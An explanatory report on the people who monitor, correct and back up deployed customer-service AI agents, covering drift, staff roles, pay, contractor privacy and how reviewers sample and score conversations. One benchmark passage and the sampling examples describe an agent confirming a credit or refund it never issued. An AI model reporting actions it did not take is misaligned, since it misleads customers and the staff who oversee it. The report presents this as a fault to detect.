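# The people who monitor, correct and back up deployed chat and voice AI

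## Why a chat or voice agent needs people after launch

A conversational agent is an AI system that talks with users by text or voice. In many businesses it also acts for them by looking up orders, changing addresses and paying refunds. Banks, shops, delivery firms and government offices use these agents as the public's first contact, a role that people used to fill. The customer-service trade calls those people "agents" too. To avoid confusion, this report calls a person who answers customers directly a *representative* and uses "agent" on its own to mean the software.

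A launched agent also needs *operations staff*, meaning everyone whose continuing job is to watch, correct, retune or back up the agent. Because of how these systems are built, an agent that answers correctly at launch can answer wrongly a few months later even if nobody has changed it. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Canadian bank BMO, describes deployment as the start of an agent's maintenance.

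### The parts of an agent, followed through one refund

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle she bought five weeks ago leaks, and that she wants her money back.

Her message goes to a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. The model outputs either a reply or a request to run other software. On its own, it has no reliable information about the shop's rules or her order, so at every turn the shop's system assembles a package of text around her message for the model to work from. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this. Each component of Nubank's package has its own version number, so staff can change one without rewriting the rest.

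Written instructions set the agent's role, tone and limits. A sample retail policy in *TRACER* (2026) requires the agent to identify the user before disclosing order details or changing anything on the account. Nubank also converts its representatives' standard procedures into "routines", ordered steps for the agent to follow. For the kettle, the agent might confirm the customer's identity, find the order, check the return window, ask about the fault and then offer the refund.

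The return window is stated in a reference document. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) explains the usual method for looking it up, retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the shop's documents into short pieces and stores them in a database. It then compares each incoming question with the pieces and adds the closest matches to the package. Staff can therefore update a document without changing the model. One refund task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, depends on retrieving the store's policy, which allows 45 days for returns instead of 30 and so makes one more item refundable. The kettle, at 35 days, would be within the 45-day window but too late for a 30-day one.

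The model acts through tools, which are connections to the shop's other software. A customer-support agent typically has 5 to 15 of them, according to Gupta and colleagues. Here one tool finds the order and another submits the refund. The refund tool may return only the status "processing", as it does in the same *AGIBenchmark* task, so the agent must check later whether the payment went through. The agent may also lack a tool it needs. In a test from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no connected tool can issue one. A language model can still write the confirmation, and the customer then waits for a credit that was never issued.

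Some requests should go to a person. A *handoff* is the open transfer of a user from the agent to a representative. The rules for it are usually written in the agent's instructions, and editing one can change how many representatives a firm needs the next day. The sample telecom policy in *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025) allows a transfer only when the request lies outside what the agent can do. A sample bank policy in *$\tau$-Knowledge* (2026) is looser in one respect, since the agent may generally transfer a user who has asked for a person four times, even if it could handle the matter. Nubank's agents hand over when a case falls outside their routines, when they fail to retrieve the data they need, or when confidence in the proposed reply is low.

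An agent that takes phone calls also needs a speech layer. In the chained design described in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents*, one program turns speech into text, the agent works on the text, and another program speaks the reply. Other designs use a single model that takes in and produces speech, or a model that listens and talks at the same time while a separate system does the reasoning. Speech recognition can fail in any of these designs, and one wrong digit in an order number can bring up another customer's order. The guide recommends testing recognition across accents, background noise, names and numbers, and having people listen to the agent's pronunciation and pace.

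Older agents work from fixed *intents* and scripts. An intent is a category of request, such as "return an item" or "track a parcel", and a designer writes the path that follows each one. Google Cloud still offers this design, which *Generative versus deterministic* calls "flows". Flows take longer to build, but the designer explicitly controls every response once a language model has recognised what the user wants. Designers can also combine scripts with generated replies, for instance by generating a reply only when the user's words match no expected intent. Google Cloud's *Data store hybrid agents* explains how to add document-based answers to an existing scripted agent. Old routes stay live unless someone removes them, and the guide suggests deleting or disabling those that the new part can handle more simply.

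### Why a working agent gets worse

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a report on the food-delivery company Keeta's customer-service agent, models the agent's behaviour as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, c)$. The next action $a_t$ depends on the conversation so far, $h_t$, and on an operating context $c = (s, w, p)$, made up of the service procedure $s$, the tools $w$ and the prompting instructions $p$. The *correct* action also depends on $c$. If a shop extends its return window from 30 days to 45, a refusal that was right before the change can become wrong, even though the model and the customer's message are the same. If the agent's documents aren't updated with the new figure, it will keep refusing those returns.

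Changing prices and policies are the most familiar cause of decline. In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners. When the magazine Entrepreneur tested it in 2024, it gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, a rate that had expired at the end of 2023. The correct figure was $16. There is always some lag when staff update the documents by hand. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) points this out for cloud-computing support, where an outage can begin well before anyone has written it up.

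The model behind an agent can also change, because most firms rent it from a vendor. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, after three. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model on Anthropic's own service have failed since November 30. Moving to a newer model avoids that failure but can introduce others. When Nubank tried GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1 in an agent that traces bank cards in the post, the new model stopped looking up the customer's data before replying unless the instructions explicitly required it. GPT-4.1 had inferred the requirement from context. Adding one instruction fixed this, and the GPT-5 version went on to perform better with customers.

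Users ask questions that nobody prepared for. When a firm launches a product, for example, the agent may have no document that answers customers' questions about it. Gupta and colleagues treat a rising rate of transfers on a new product as a sign of this. Testing before launch catches only part of the problem. Keeta trained its own model on past conversations to replace a more expensive one, GPT-5.4. The new model completed far more simulated cases than the untrained version, but in live use its customer satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to rare situations that arise only once a model's own replies affect what happens next.

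The last cause is old material that everyone has forgotten. For example, the supermarket chain Woolworths had to remove birthday lines from its assistant. According to RNZ (2026), a team member had written them several years earlier.

Organisations tend to underestimate all this. *Exploring Links between Conversational Agent Design Challenges and Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Sadek and Mougenot, 2024) lists thirteen recurring problems in teams that build conversational agents, including outdated knowledge and a lack of continuous monitoring. The list comes from an earlier review and predates most of today's agents, but newer designs have removed none of the causes of decline and have added another, the rented model.

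### The work as a cycle

Operations staff respond by going round a loop: observe, diagnose, change, test, release, and observe again.

Observation starts with finished conversations. A *quality reviewer* reads or listens to them and scores them, often with the help of a *model judge*, an AI model that scores or flags another agent's conversations. Staff also watch summary figures, including the containment rate and the resolution rate. The *containment rate* is the share of conversations that end without reaching a representative, whether or not the user's problem was solved. The *resolution rate* is the share in which it was solved. If 800 of 1,000 refund conversations never reach a representative, the containment rate is 80%. But if 300 of those 800 customers gave up after a wrong refusal, the resolution rate cannot exceed 70%, even if representatives solve all of the other 200. Wrong refusals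 caused by an outdated returns policy can therefore leave the containment rate high, or even raise it.

Diagnosis means finding the part at fault. If the agent refused the kettle refund, the returns document may be out of date, or the search may have missed the relevant passage. The instructions may be ambiguous, the order tool may have returned a wrong date, or the model may have ignored a rule it was given. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that logs each step so that staff can tell which part failed; a question that no document covers goes to the people who maintain the help pages. Jiang and colleagues warn against blaming the model for every failure, because training it to compensate for a broken component leaves the component broken.

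*Retuning* is any change to a live agent's behaviour, through its instructions, reference material, rules, tools or model. Much of this work is the job of the *conversation designer*, who writes and revises what the agent says, asks and is allowed to do. Sometimes the fix has to be made outside the agent. For example, the UK's Department for Business and Trade has begun auditing and unpublishing outdated government web pages because AI bots were spreading false information about government (DBT, 2026).

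Any change to an agent can make it worse at something else. Shu and colleagues note that an update can raise overall accuracy while making one kind of task worse, and that a later update can bring back a fault that staff had already fixed. Their system audits mortgage documents and does not chat with customers, but the risk is the same wherever people keep rewriting instructions. The standard defence is a *regression test*, in which staff rerun a stored set of past cases before a release to check that nothing has broken. Nubank then gives the new version 1–5% of conversations and monitors satisfaction, transfers and errors before expanding its use.

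Some conversations cannot wait for the next release, so they go to a representative or, if a user talks of suicide or threatens someone, for example, to a safety team. *Escalation staff* are the people who receive conversations that the agent cannot or should not finish, including dangerous ones. *Hidden assistance* is a separate practice in which a person helps during the conversation and nobody tells the user.

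AI now does much of the work of monitoring and correcting deployed agents. At Keeta, an outside model inspects conversations around the clock, identifies what caused failures and drafts repairs. After five rounds of retraining, customer satisfaction was 1.7 points higher than with GPT-5.4. People still write the policies, repair faulty tools and instructions, review some of the cases that the software cannot settle, and approve each release. They are still needed partly because a business's records are incomplete. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to build a customer-service agent from a company's files and, in some tasks, by questioning a simulated client who held requirements missing from the files. The best system's agents passed 23.9% of test conversations, compared with 82.2% for an expert-written reference agent. The AI systems asked the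 client almost nothing. Building an agent from scratch is harder than correcting one, so the gap probably overstates the difficulty of maintenance, but a reviewer who finds a strange refund decision also has to know whom to ask about it.

### Two groups of staff, and three questions

Representatives serve customers directly, while operations staff review and retune the agent, which affects conversations they never take part in. Reports about "the humans behind the AI" often merge the two groups, although a firm can cut one and keep the other. Meincke and Terwiesch distinguish several arrangements that are all called "human in the loop". In one, a person approves each chatbot reply before the customer sees it. In another, the chatbot answers alone and managers audit the conversations later. The same employee can both serve customers and help improve the agent, so it matters which tasks a person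 has the time and authority to do. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a support operation in which representatives flag missing policies while serving customers, and those flags are used to improve the AI.

Three questions about this work remain. The first is whether it amounts to *oversight*, meaning that people can notice when a system is going wrong, understand the problem, and stop or change the system in time. For example, an audit may reveal a wrong refund rule only after it has affected thousands of customers. The second is how the work grows with use. Reading transcripts takes longer as conversations multiply, but correcting a returns policy takes about as long for a million customers as for a thousand. The third is what a firm loses when it cuts these jobs, and how soon anyone would notice.

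## Who does the work and on what terms

Firms have not settled on names for these jobs, or even on whether they are separate jobs. Atlassian, which makes business software, describes an "AI support manager" who monitors an AI agent and reviews its past conversations, but presents this as a change in how existing support teams work, not as a new post. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, sets out four specialist roles in its *2026 customer service planning series*. It recommends giving each role to an existing employee for five to ten hours a week at first, and expects the roles to become full-time once the agent handles 50–70% of incoming conversations.

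Most public detail about these jobs comes from vendors and job advertisements. These sources show what employers want, which may differ from what the people they hire do.

### Designers and knowledge editors

A conversation designer works mainly from transcripts and summary figures. Intercom's *AI Conversation Designer* is an advertisement for someone to manage Fin on the company's own help desk. The designer reads transcripts, rewrites Fin's guidance, adjusts how conversations are routed to teams, and tracks the resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The designer also joins sales calls and appears on podcasts. The job reports to Ruth O'Brien, who is listed as director of customer support in an earlier Intercom article, *A whole new world*. Applicants need three years' experience of complex customer problems but only one year with Intercom's software.

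Much of the designer's work is turning procedures written for human representatives into instructions for the AI agent. These procedures leave a good deal to common sense, such as what to do when a customer has a faulty kettle but no order number, so the designer has to write out the conditions, exceptions and fallback steps. At Intercom, the designer then runs simulated conversations to find where the agent gives confused or overconfident answers. Designers also plan how the agent hands a conversation over to a representative, including what the representative learns about the conversation so far.

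Some designers can change what the agent does as well as what it says. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses Fin for its own customer support. Its *Support Operations Specialist, AI Agent Management* edits Fin's guidance and builds the connections that let it refund payments and manage subscriptions. Anthropic wants someone who doesn't need an engineer's help for every change. Because a mistake can pay out money, the job includes building checks on each transaction and handling exceptions.

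Vendors employ designers too. In Decagon's *Conversation Designer* (2026), the designer advises companies that buy its agents, compares synthetic voices from different suppliers, and writes scoring guides for colleagues. One guide can affect many companies' agents.

The *knowledge editor* maintains the reference material. Intercom calls this person a knowledge manager and expects them to update articles after every product change, remove duplicates and resolve contradictions. In the kettle case, the editor should notice that one page gives a 30-day return window and another gives 45 days. Editors at Intercom can also write "snippets", short texts that the agent uses but that do not appear in the public help pages. A snippet allows a quick correction, but customers browsing the help pages cannot spot an error in it. Anthropic has advertised for an editor to write both its public help articles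 and the material for its AI support system.

Older agents needed a different kind of writing. *A recipe for building a conversational AI team* (Jia and Pai, 2021) describes copywriters at Google Cloud's client firms who had to think of 10 to 15 ways a traveller might ask for a flight to Paris, so that the software would recognise the request. Language models recognise such variations without a list, so writers now work on the firm's answers rather than the customer's questions.

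In Intercom's scheme, an "AI operations lead" decides who fixes what. The lead reads conversations, passes missing content to the knowledge editor, corrects the agent's behaviour directly, and refers failed actions to a technical specialist. They decide which questions the agent must never answer, and report results to management. According to Intercom, firms often promote someone from support operations into the role. Intercom warns that without such a person, a 2% dip in performance can become a 10% drop within days. It offers no data for this, and it benefits when clients look after its product.

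### Quality reviewers

HighLevel, which sells software to small businesses, has advertised for a "Quality Analyst II" to review an AI system that briefs the company's advisers before calls, prompts them during calls and writes summaries afterwards. The system assists staff rather than talking to the public, but reviewing it is much like reviewing a public-facing one. The analyst checks each output and labels any fault by severity and type: an invented fact, missing context, a wrong action, an unsuitable tone or a gap in the reference material. Reviewers meet in calibration sessions to keep their scoring consistent.

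HighLevel's analyst can also rewrite prompts, correct reference entries, and test and release those changes. The analyst sends faults in the underlying platform to engineers, with an example that reproduces the problem. Even a part-time reviewer may cover this whole cycle. In Virtual Vocations' June 2026 listing *AI Quality Analyst*, the reviewer reads a text-message agent's live conversations, writes a test that reproduces each bad reply, corrects the content and reruns the tests.

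Contract reviewers usually work less directly on the agent. Alignerr, a platform that supplies people to evaluate AI, offers hourly contracts of 10 to 40 hours a week in its *AI Chatbot Quality Analyst* listing. These reviewers identify where AI conversations fail, and other people use their evaluations to improve the systems.

The number of "quality analysts" at a firm may reveal little about how many people watch its AI, because people with such titles may monitor human representatives instead. At the outsourcing company TP, quality staff listen to representatives' calls and score them against a standard from TP and its client. Software can also blur the line between monitoring AI and monitoring people. Intercom offers an automatic score for conversations, including some that pass from Fin to a representative. In *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for clients' lawyers and security staff, Sher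 explains that clients may not use this score to evaluate individual representatives, partly because EU law could class that as a high-risk use of AI.

### Representatives and hidden assistants

A representative sees the customer's account and the current conversation, and can usually change only the outcome of that case. In 2019 researchers from the software company Salesforce watched 38 representatives at two outsourced centres in Manila and reported their findings that year in *Empowered, Confident, and Prepared*. The representatives worked at night for a fitness-technology company with customers in the United States and Britain. After each phone call they had about 15 seconds to write up the case before the system connected the next call. Average handling time was a common target. Representatives left their phones and pens in lockers because client companies feared that someone would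 steal customer data.

The researchers also wanted to know what representatives thought of automation, but few would talk while supervisors were walking the floor within earshot. Their account covers only two workplaces and predates today's AI agents, which take many of the simpler questions. In Intercom's *Transformation in action*, support teams report that representatives now also help to train AI systems, and many organisations have written AI duties into job descriptions. A representative with 15 seconds between calls has little time to report that the AI agent's returns policy is out of date, so representatives can do this work only if the firm also relaxes its targets.

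Hidden assistants are harder to find in advertisements. One possible example is Hire Overseas' advertisement for an *AI Quality Analyst* at a start-up whose agents make calls and send texts as part of coordinating home care. The analyst reads the transcripts and messages, flags cases that the system cannot handle, alerts customers and colleagues, and steps in when needed. The work is high-volume, with tight deadlines, from 9 to 5 Eastern time on weekdays. It is unclear from the advertisement whether the people on the other end know that a person may intervene, so this may or may not be hidden assistance. The order takers who backed up the drive-through AI of the restaurant-technology firm Presto are a clearer case.

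### Safety investigators and engineers

Safety staff see the conversations that other people or software have flagged as dangerous. OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* reviews user reports and urgent internal cases, decides them under company policy and the law, and suggests changes to policy or to the model's behaviour. The team works around the clock, so the job includes nights, weekends and holidays. OpenAI's more specialised *Abuse Investigator* deals with violent attacks and terrorism, and searches usage data, develops signals for detecting threats, and briefs senior leaders. For this post, OpenAI asks for at least 12 years' experience in fields such as threat assessment, policing or social work. At Anthropic, a separate team covers suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and emotional dependence on AI.

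The engineer who releases changes often has the widest power over an agent, and often works for the vendor. Sierra's *Software Engineer, Agent* describes an engineer at this agent vendor who has full responsibility for a client's agent, from the first pilot through launch and later changes. Sierra's older *Meet the AI agent engineer* follows one engineer who worked with the audio company Sonos on an agent that fixes speaker connections. Sierra's engineers also decide where the language model may generate the agent's wording and where regulations require fixed wording that bypasses it.

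A firm that deploys an AI agent may have its own technical specialist. In Intercom's scheme, this person builds the agent's refund and account tools and makes sure staff can audit and reverse each action. Start-ups often combine these jobs. One listing on the site of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, is for an "agent product manager" who spends much of the week building agents and works with engineers when one gets stuck.

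### Four companies behind one conversation

When the customer with the leaking kettle contacts the shop, her conversation may also involve the vendor of the shop's AI agent, the developer of the model and an outsourcing firm that employs the representatives, though she thinks she is dealing only with the shop.

Sher describes how Intercom divides responsibility with its clients. The client supplies the reference material, guidance and procedures, tests them before launch, and decides whether its use of the agent is lawful. The client keeps these responsibilities even when the instructions began as an Intercom template or were written by an AI. Intercom chooses the models and may combine several, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore be both Intercom's customer and its supplier. If the shop's agent refuses the kettle because a document is out of date, the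 mistake is the shop's. If the agent starts refusing after Intercom changes a model, the shop's staff may notice the change without knowing why it happened.

The shop can read the transcript of the conversation and compare it with the order. Intercom may use clients' conversations to provide and improve its service, and it trains some of its own models on anonymised versions unless a client opts out. It also sends the text to the outside model developer and has no feature for removing personal details first. Its contracts require such developers to delete the text after producing a reply and not to train on it.

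Firms that deal directly with a model developer face different defaults. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may include users' messages and the model's replies. Approved firms can have that content left out, but OpenAI still keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes an OpenAI rule that lets employees open stored business data if they need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and also gives access to specialised outside contractors.

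These promises can change with the model. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, even if their contracts had promised no storage. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* explains that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years and that approved reviewers could read it, with their access logged. Many businesses declined to use the model. Anthropic then agreed to let eligible companies use it without storage until a new system could hold the data on servers the customers chose. A vendor that promises its clients no storage, as Intercom does, would have had to avoid the model or get an exception.

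A reviewer can also see a conversation without having the information needed to judge it. A reviewer at the model developer might read the refusal of the kettle refund without the shop's current policy or the full order history. That reviewer could recognise a threat or an attempted fraud, but might not be able to tell whether 35 days was too late.

### Pay, contracts and distressing material

Advertised pay differs widely even within one role. Cresta's *Associate Conversational AI Designer* (2026) offers $60,000–95,000 for a junior designer, while Zoom's *Lead AI Conversational Designer* offers $146,700–339,300. Contract work can also pay well. Mercor's *customer support representative* (2026), despite its title, is a contract for people with support experience to evaluate AI, at $80–120 an hour. Over 2,000 hours that would be $160,000–240,000, although a contractor may not get that many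 hours. Virtual Vocations' *Conversation Quality Analyst* is an hourly reviewing job that requires no background in AI or linguistics. The figures below are advertised US ranges, not actual earnings.

| Role | Sees | May change | Sample terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation designer | Transcripts, satisfaction and resolution figures | Instructions, routing, handoffs, sometimes tools | Decagon: $160,000–200,000 plus equity. Anthropic: $131,040–165,000 |
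| Knowledge editor | Help articles, questions the agent answered badly | Reference material | Anthropic: $131,000–165,000 |
| Quality reviewer on staff | Transcripts, AI summaries | Scores, sometimes prompts and documents | HighLevel: post in the customer-success department |
| Quality reviewer on contract | Conversations supplied for rating | Ratings | Alignerr: hourly, 10–40 hours a week. Mercor: $80–120 an hour |
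| Representative | Customer's account, current conversation | Outcome of one case | *Empowered, Confident, and Prepared*: night shifts, about 15 seconds between calls |
| Live monitor who may step in | Call transcripts, text messages | Outcome of one case | Hire Overseas: full-time, remote, weekdays |
| Safety staff | Flagged conversations, user reports, usage data | Outcome of a case, detection signals | OpenAI: $189,000–210,000 plus equity for response analysts. OpenAI: $288,000–425,000 plus equity for investigators |
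| Engineer or agent builder | The whole agent in live use | Nearly all of it | Y Combinator: $120,000–210,000 plus equity |

OpenAI warns applicants for both safety jobs that they may see sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing material, and it wants investigators who have already coped with similar work. The investigators' material includes content related to child safety. Contractors who rate ordinary conversations can also see intimate or explicit material, as happened at Meta, even though they did not apply for a safety job.

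### The contractors who read Meta AI's chats

In August 2025 Business Insider published interviews with four contract workers who had reviewed users' conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, a similar platform owned by the data company Scale AI. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports their accounts of people talking to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner, and sometimes sending it explicit photographs. The contractors said they saw unredacted personal data more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other technology companies. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* adds that the chats contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that two of the four workers had seen users' selfies.

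Meta did not deny that contractors read the chats. It told Fortune that it limits the personal information they see and instructs them how to handle it. It added that contractors on personalisation projects may see some personal information under its published privacy policy. Accounts from four people cannot establish how common such data was across a service with a billion monthly users. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident because it violated privacy rights, but it relies on press articles and so adds no independent evidence.

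The practice dates back to at least 2019. Smith recalls reports from that year that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from its voice assistant Siri, and that Amazon had thousands of people around the world transcribing clips from Alexa. Typed chats may expose more than those recordings did, because users now confide in chatbots at length.

A later dispute shows how insecure such work can be. In February 2026, workers at Sama, a Kenya-based contractor, told journalists that the footage they labelled from Meta's smart glasses included intimate scenes. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended the contract about two months later. The timing alone does not prove that the complaints were the reason. But a client can end a whole team's work by ending one contract, which gives contractors a strong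 reason to keep quiet about what they see.

### How far "ghost work" fits

The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term *ghost work* in their 2019 book of that name to describe work that customers believe is automated but that people do. In their account, companies break this work into small tasks and send them over the internet to paid contractors, who get no credit. Gray and Suri warn in the subtitle of "a new global underclass", but they grant that some workers value the flexible hours. Lilly Irani, who studies labour at the University of California, San Diego, argues that companies have a motive to hide these workers because investors prefer a business that grows through software to one that needs more staff and offices.

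Hidden assistance fits this definition best. It also fits Irani's motive, because the firm needs more people as its customers increase.

The Meta reviewers mostly fit this description. They worked on contract through online platforms, and many users probably didn't know they existed. But the chatbot did write the replies. Users were mistaken about who might read their messages, which is more a privacy problem than a case of false automation.

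Salaried designers don't fit the description of ghost workers well. Customers rarely know about them, but they have job titles, steady pay and sometimes equity, and vendors like to publicise their work. Sierra publishes articles about its engineers, and Decagon tells applicants that a successful AI agent needs guidance throughout its life. The motive Irani identifies for hiding workers is weaker here because one designer's changes can serve any number of customers. Safety investigators are less visible to users, but they earn $288,000 or more and are not an underclass. Most representatives are not ghost workers either, since customers know they are talking to a person, although the Manila centres show that visible work can also be tightly controlled.

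The thesis also barely covers authority, which matters a great deal for correcting an agent. A designer at Intercom and a contractor on a rating platform may notice the same wrong answer in similar conversations. The designer can rewrite the instruction that led to it, while the contractor submits a rating and may never learn whether anyone acted on it.

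## Choosing which conversations to read and scoring them

A shop whose agent handles a million conversations a month cannot have people read them all, so its quality reviewers must choose which ones to check. They can read a random sample, concentrate on risky topics, follow up complaints, use software to flag suspicious conversations, or learn from tests that outsiders run. Each method misses some kinds of fault, so a careful team uses several.

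### Random sampling and its arithmetic

A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so it is the best way to estimate how often the agent goes wrong overall. If reviewers read 400 random conversations and find faults in 20, they can estimate a fault rate of 5%, give or take about two percentage points. The margin is almost the same whether the 400 came from 100,000 conversations or 10 million.

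Random sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs in a share $p$ of conversations and reviewers read $n$ of them. The chance that one conversation is free of the fault is $1-p$, and the chance that all $n$ are free of it is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Take a fault that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, such as the agent confirming a refund that it never submitted.

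| Conversations read | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 30,000 | about 95% |

If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 may contain two or three examples or none. A team that reads 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. At a million conversations a month, the fault affects about 100 customers.

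Reviewers can also use the formula when they find no faults. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$ gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no faults in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

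These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only 80% of them, reading 30,000 conversations gives a 91% chance of catching the fault instead of 95%. A false refund confirmation is easy to overlook because the transcript looks like good service, and only the payment records show that no money moved. If the order tool fails for one afternoon, a sample from any other day will not include the failure.

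### Risky topics, complaints and automatic flags

Reviewers can find rare faults with far less reading if they know which kinds of conversation contain them. Suppose refunds make up 2% of the shop's conversations and all the false confirmations occur in them. The fault then affects 1 in 200 refund conversations. Reading 600 refund conversations gives reviewers the same 95% chance of seeing it as reading 30,000 conversations picked at random from the whole set.

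Reviewers who sample by topic learn nothing about the topics they skip. If the agent starts telling customers to repair a leaking kettle while it is plugged in, people who read only refund conversations may never find out. Sampling by topic also distorts the overall fault rate unless someone corrects for it. Suppose refunds make up 2% of conversations, and 5% of refund conversations and 0.5% of all others contain a fault. The true overall rate is 0.59%, but a team that reads equal numbers from both groups and pools the results will get 2.75%, nearly five times the true rate. The team can correct this by multiplying each group's fault rate by that group's share of all conversations and adding the results.

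Complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. But users can complain only about faults they notice. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may assume the refusal is correct, and a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it. Complaining can also affect a user's privacy. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* states that when someone reports a problem to Alexa or clicks the thumbs-down icon, Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript even if the user later deletes their history.

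Automatic flags come from software that checks every conversation. A simple rule might look for the word "lawyer", a customer who asks the same question three times, or a refund confirmation with no matching payment. More elaborate tools calculate several measures at once. *Designing Effective Interview Chatbots* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that scores an interview chatbot from its transcripts and suggests improvements. The researchers compared ten chatbots, some built with the tool, in live chats with 1,349 people. The chatbots built with it conducted better interviews and gave people a better experience. One of the researchers worked for Juji, the company whose chatbot platform they used.

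Before building the tool, Han and colleagues interviewed five students who had just tried to design a chatbot. Almost all of them wanted advice on what to change as well as a score, and the team concluded that the tool should attach examples from real conversations. Flags should also include the relevant lines of the transcript so that reviewers can act on them faster.

A rule finds only the faults its writer anticipated. If the agent politely states the wrong return window, the conversation may contain no angry word or failed payment to trigger a flag.

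### Tests from outside

Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot and check the answers. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to do this with seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's popular autocomplete suggestions, so that the questions would resemble what voters ask.

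Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives results up to October. In that month's sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The researchers also judged that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's about one in four and ChatGPT's about one in ten.

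The researchers also asked some questions in Spanish and found a gap that a test in English alone would have missed. The services refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Outside testers may not be testing the same system the public uses. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported Anthropic's response to a nonprofit's test, which was that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web version. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) described a test through developer interfaces in which experts, including election officials, rated half of the answers inaccurate. The article acknowledged that those interfaces do not always give the same answers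 as the public chatbots.

Other tests in 2026 produced higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May study by Forum AI that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. These figures do not establish a trend, because the testers chose different questions and services, and counting incomplete answers is a looser standard than counting factual errors.

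Outside tests are useful to a firm because the testers do not share its assumptions about what might go wrong. Microsoft told NPR that it had since improved Copilot's election answers. However, outsiders cannot see what happens in customers' accounts. They could ask the shop's agent about its returns policy, but they would have to buy a kettle and send it back to find out whether refunds arrive.

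### Building a scorecard

Reviewers need to answer the same list of questions, called a scorecard, about each conversation they have selected. Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019) describes a short scorecard that people had used to grade Siri recordings. Graders judged whether the user meant to wake Siri, whether Siri heard the request accurately, and whether it responded appropriately. According to The Guardian, they also considered whether Siri could be expected to help with the request.

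Separate questions help staff find the faulty part. If Siri woke by accident, the problem is in the software that listens for its name. If it woke correctly but transcribed the request wrongly, the problem is in speech recognition, and there is little point in criticising the reply.

"Appropriately" leaves a lot to the reviewer's opinion. A more precise question lists what a good answer must contain. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of how clinical AI agents cope with interruptions, reviewers assessed an answer about sensitivity to bright light. They could answer yes only if the agent had conveyed all three required points: that some sensitivity is normal, when the patient should seek further help, and what to do in a mild case.

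For the shop's refund conversations, a scorecard might look like this.

| Question | Evidence | Severity if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent confirm the customer's identity before discussing the order? | Transcript | Critical |
| Did it apply the return window in force that day? | Dated returns policy | Critical |
| Did every action that it reported take place? | Payment and order records | Critical |
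| Did it hand the customer over when the rules required it? | Handoff rules | Major |
| Did it explain what would happen next? | Transcript | Minor |

A team can draft such a list by reading a few dozen conversations, describing each fault in ordinary words and grouping similar faults. Reviewers also need "not applicable" and "cannot tell" as possible answers, or they will guess. Many "cannot tell" answers may mean that reviewers lack access to the records they need.

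Adding up the answers into a single score can hide serious faults. An agent that announced a refund it never made could still score four out of five. It is safer to fail any conversation with a critical fault and report minor faults separately.

### Measuring and settling disagreements between reviewers

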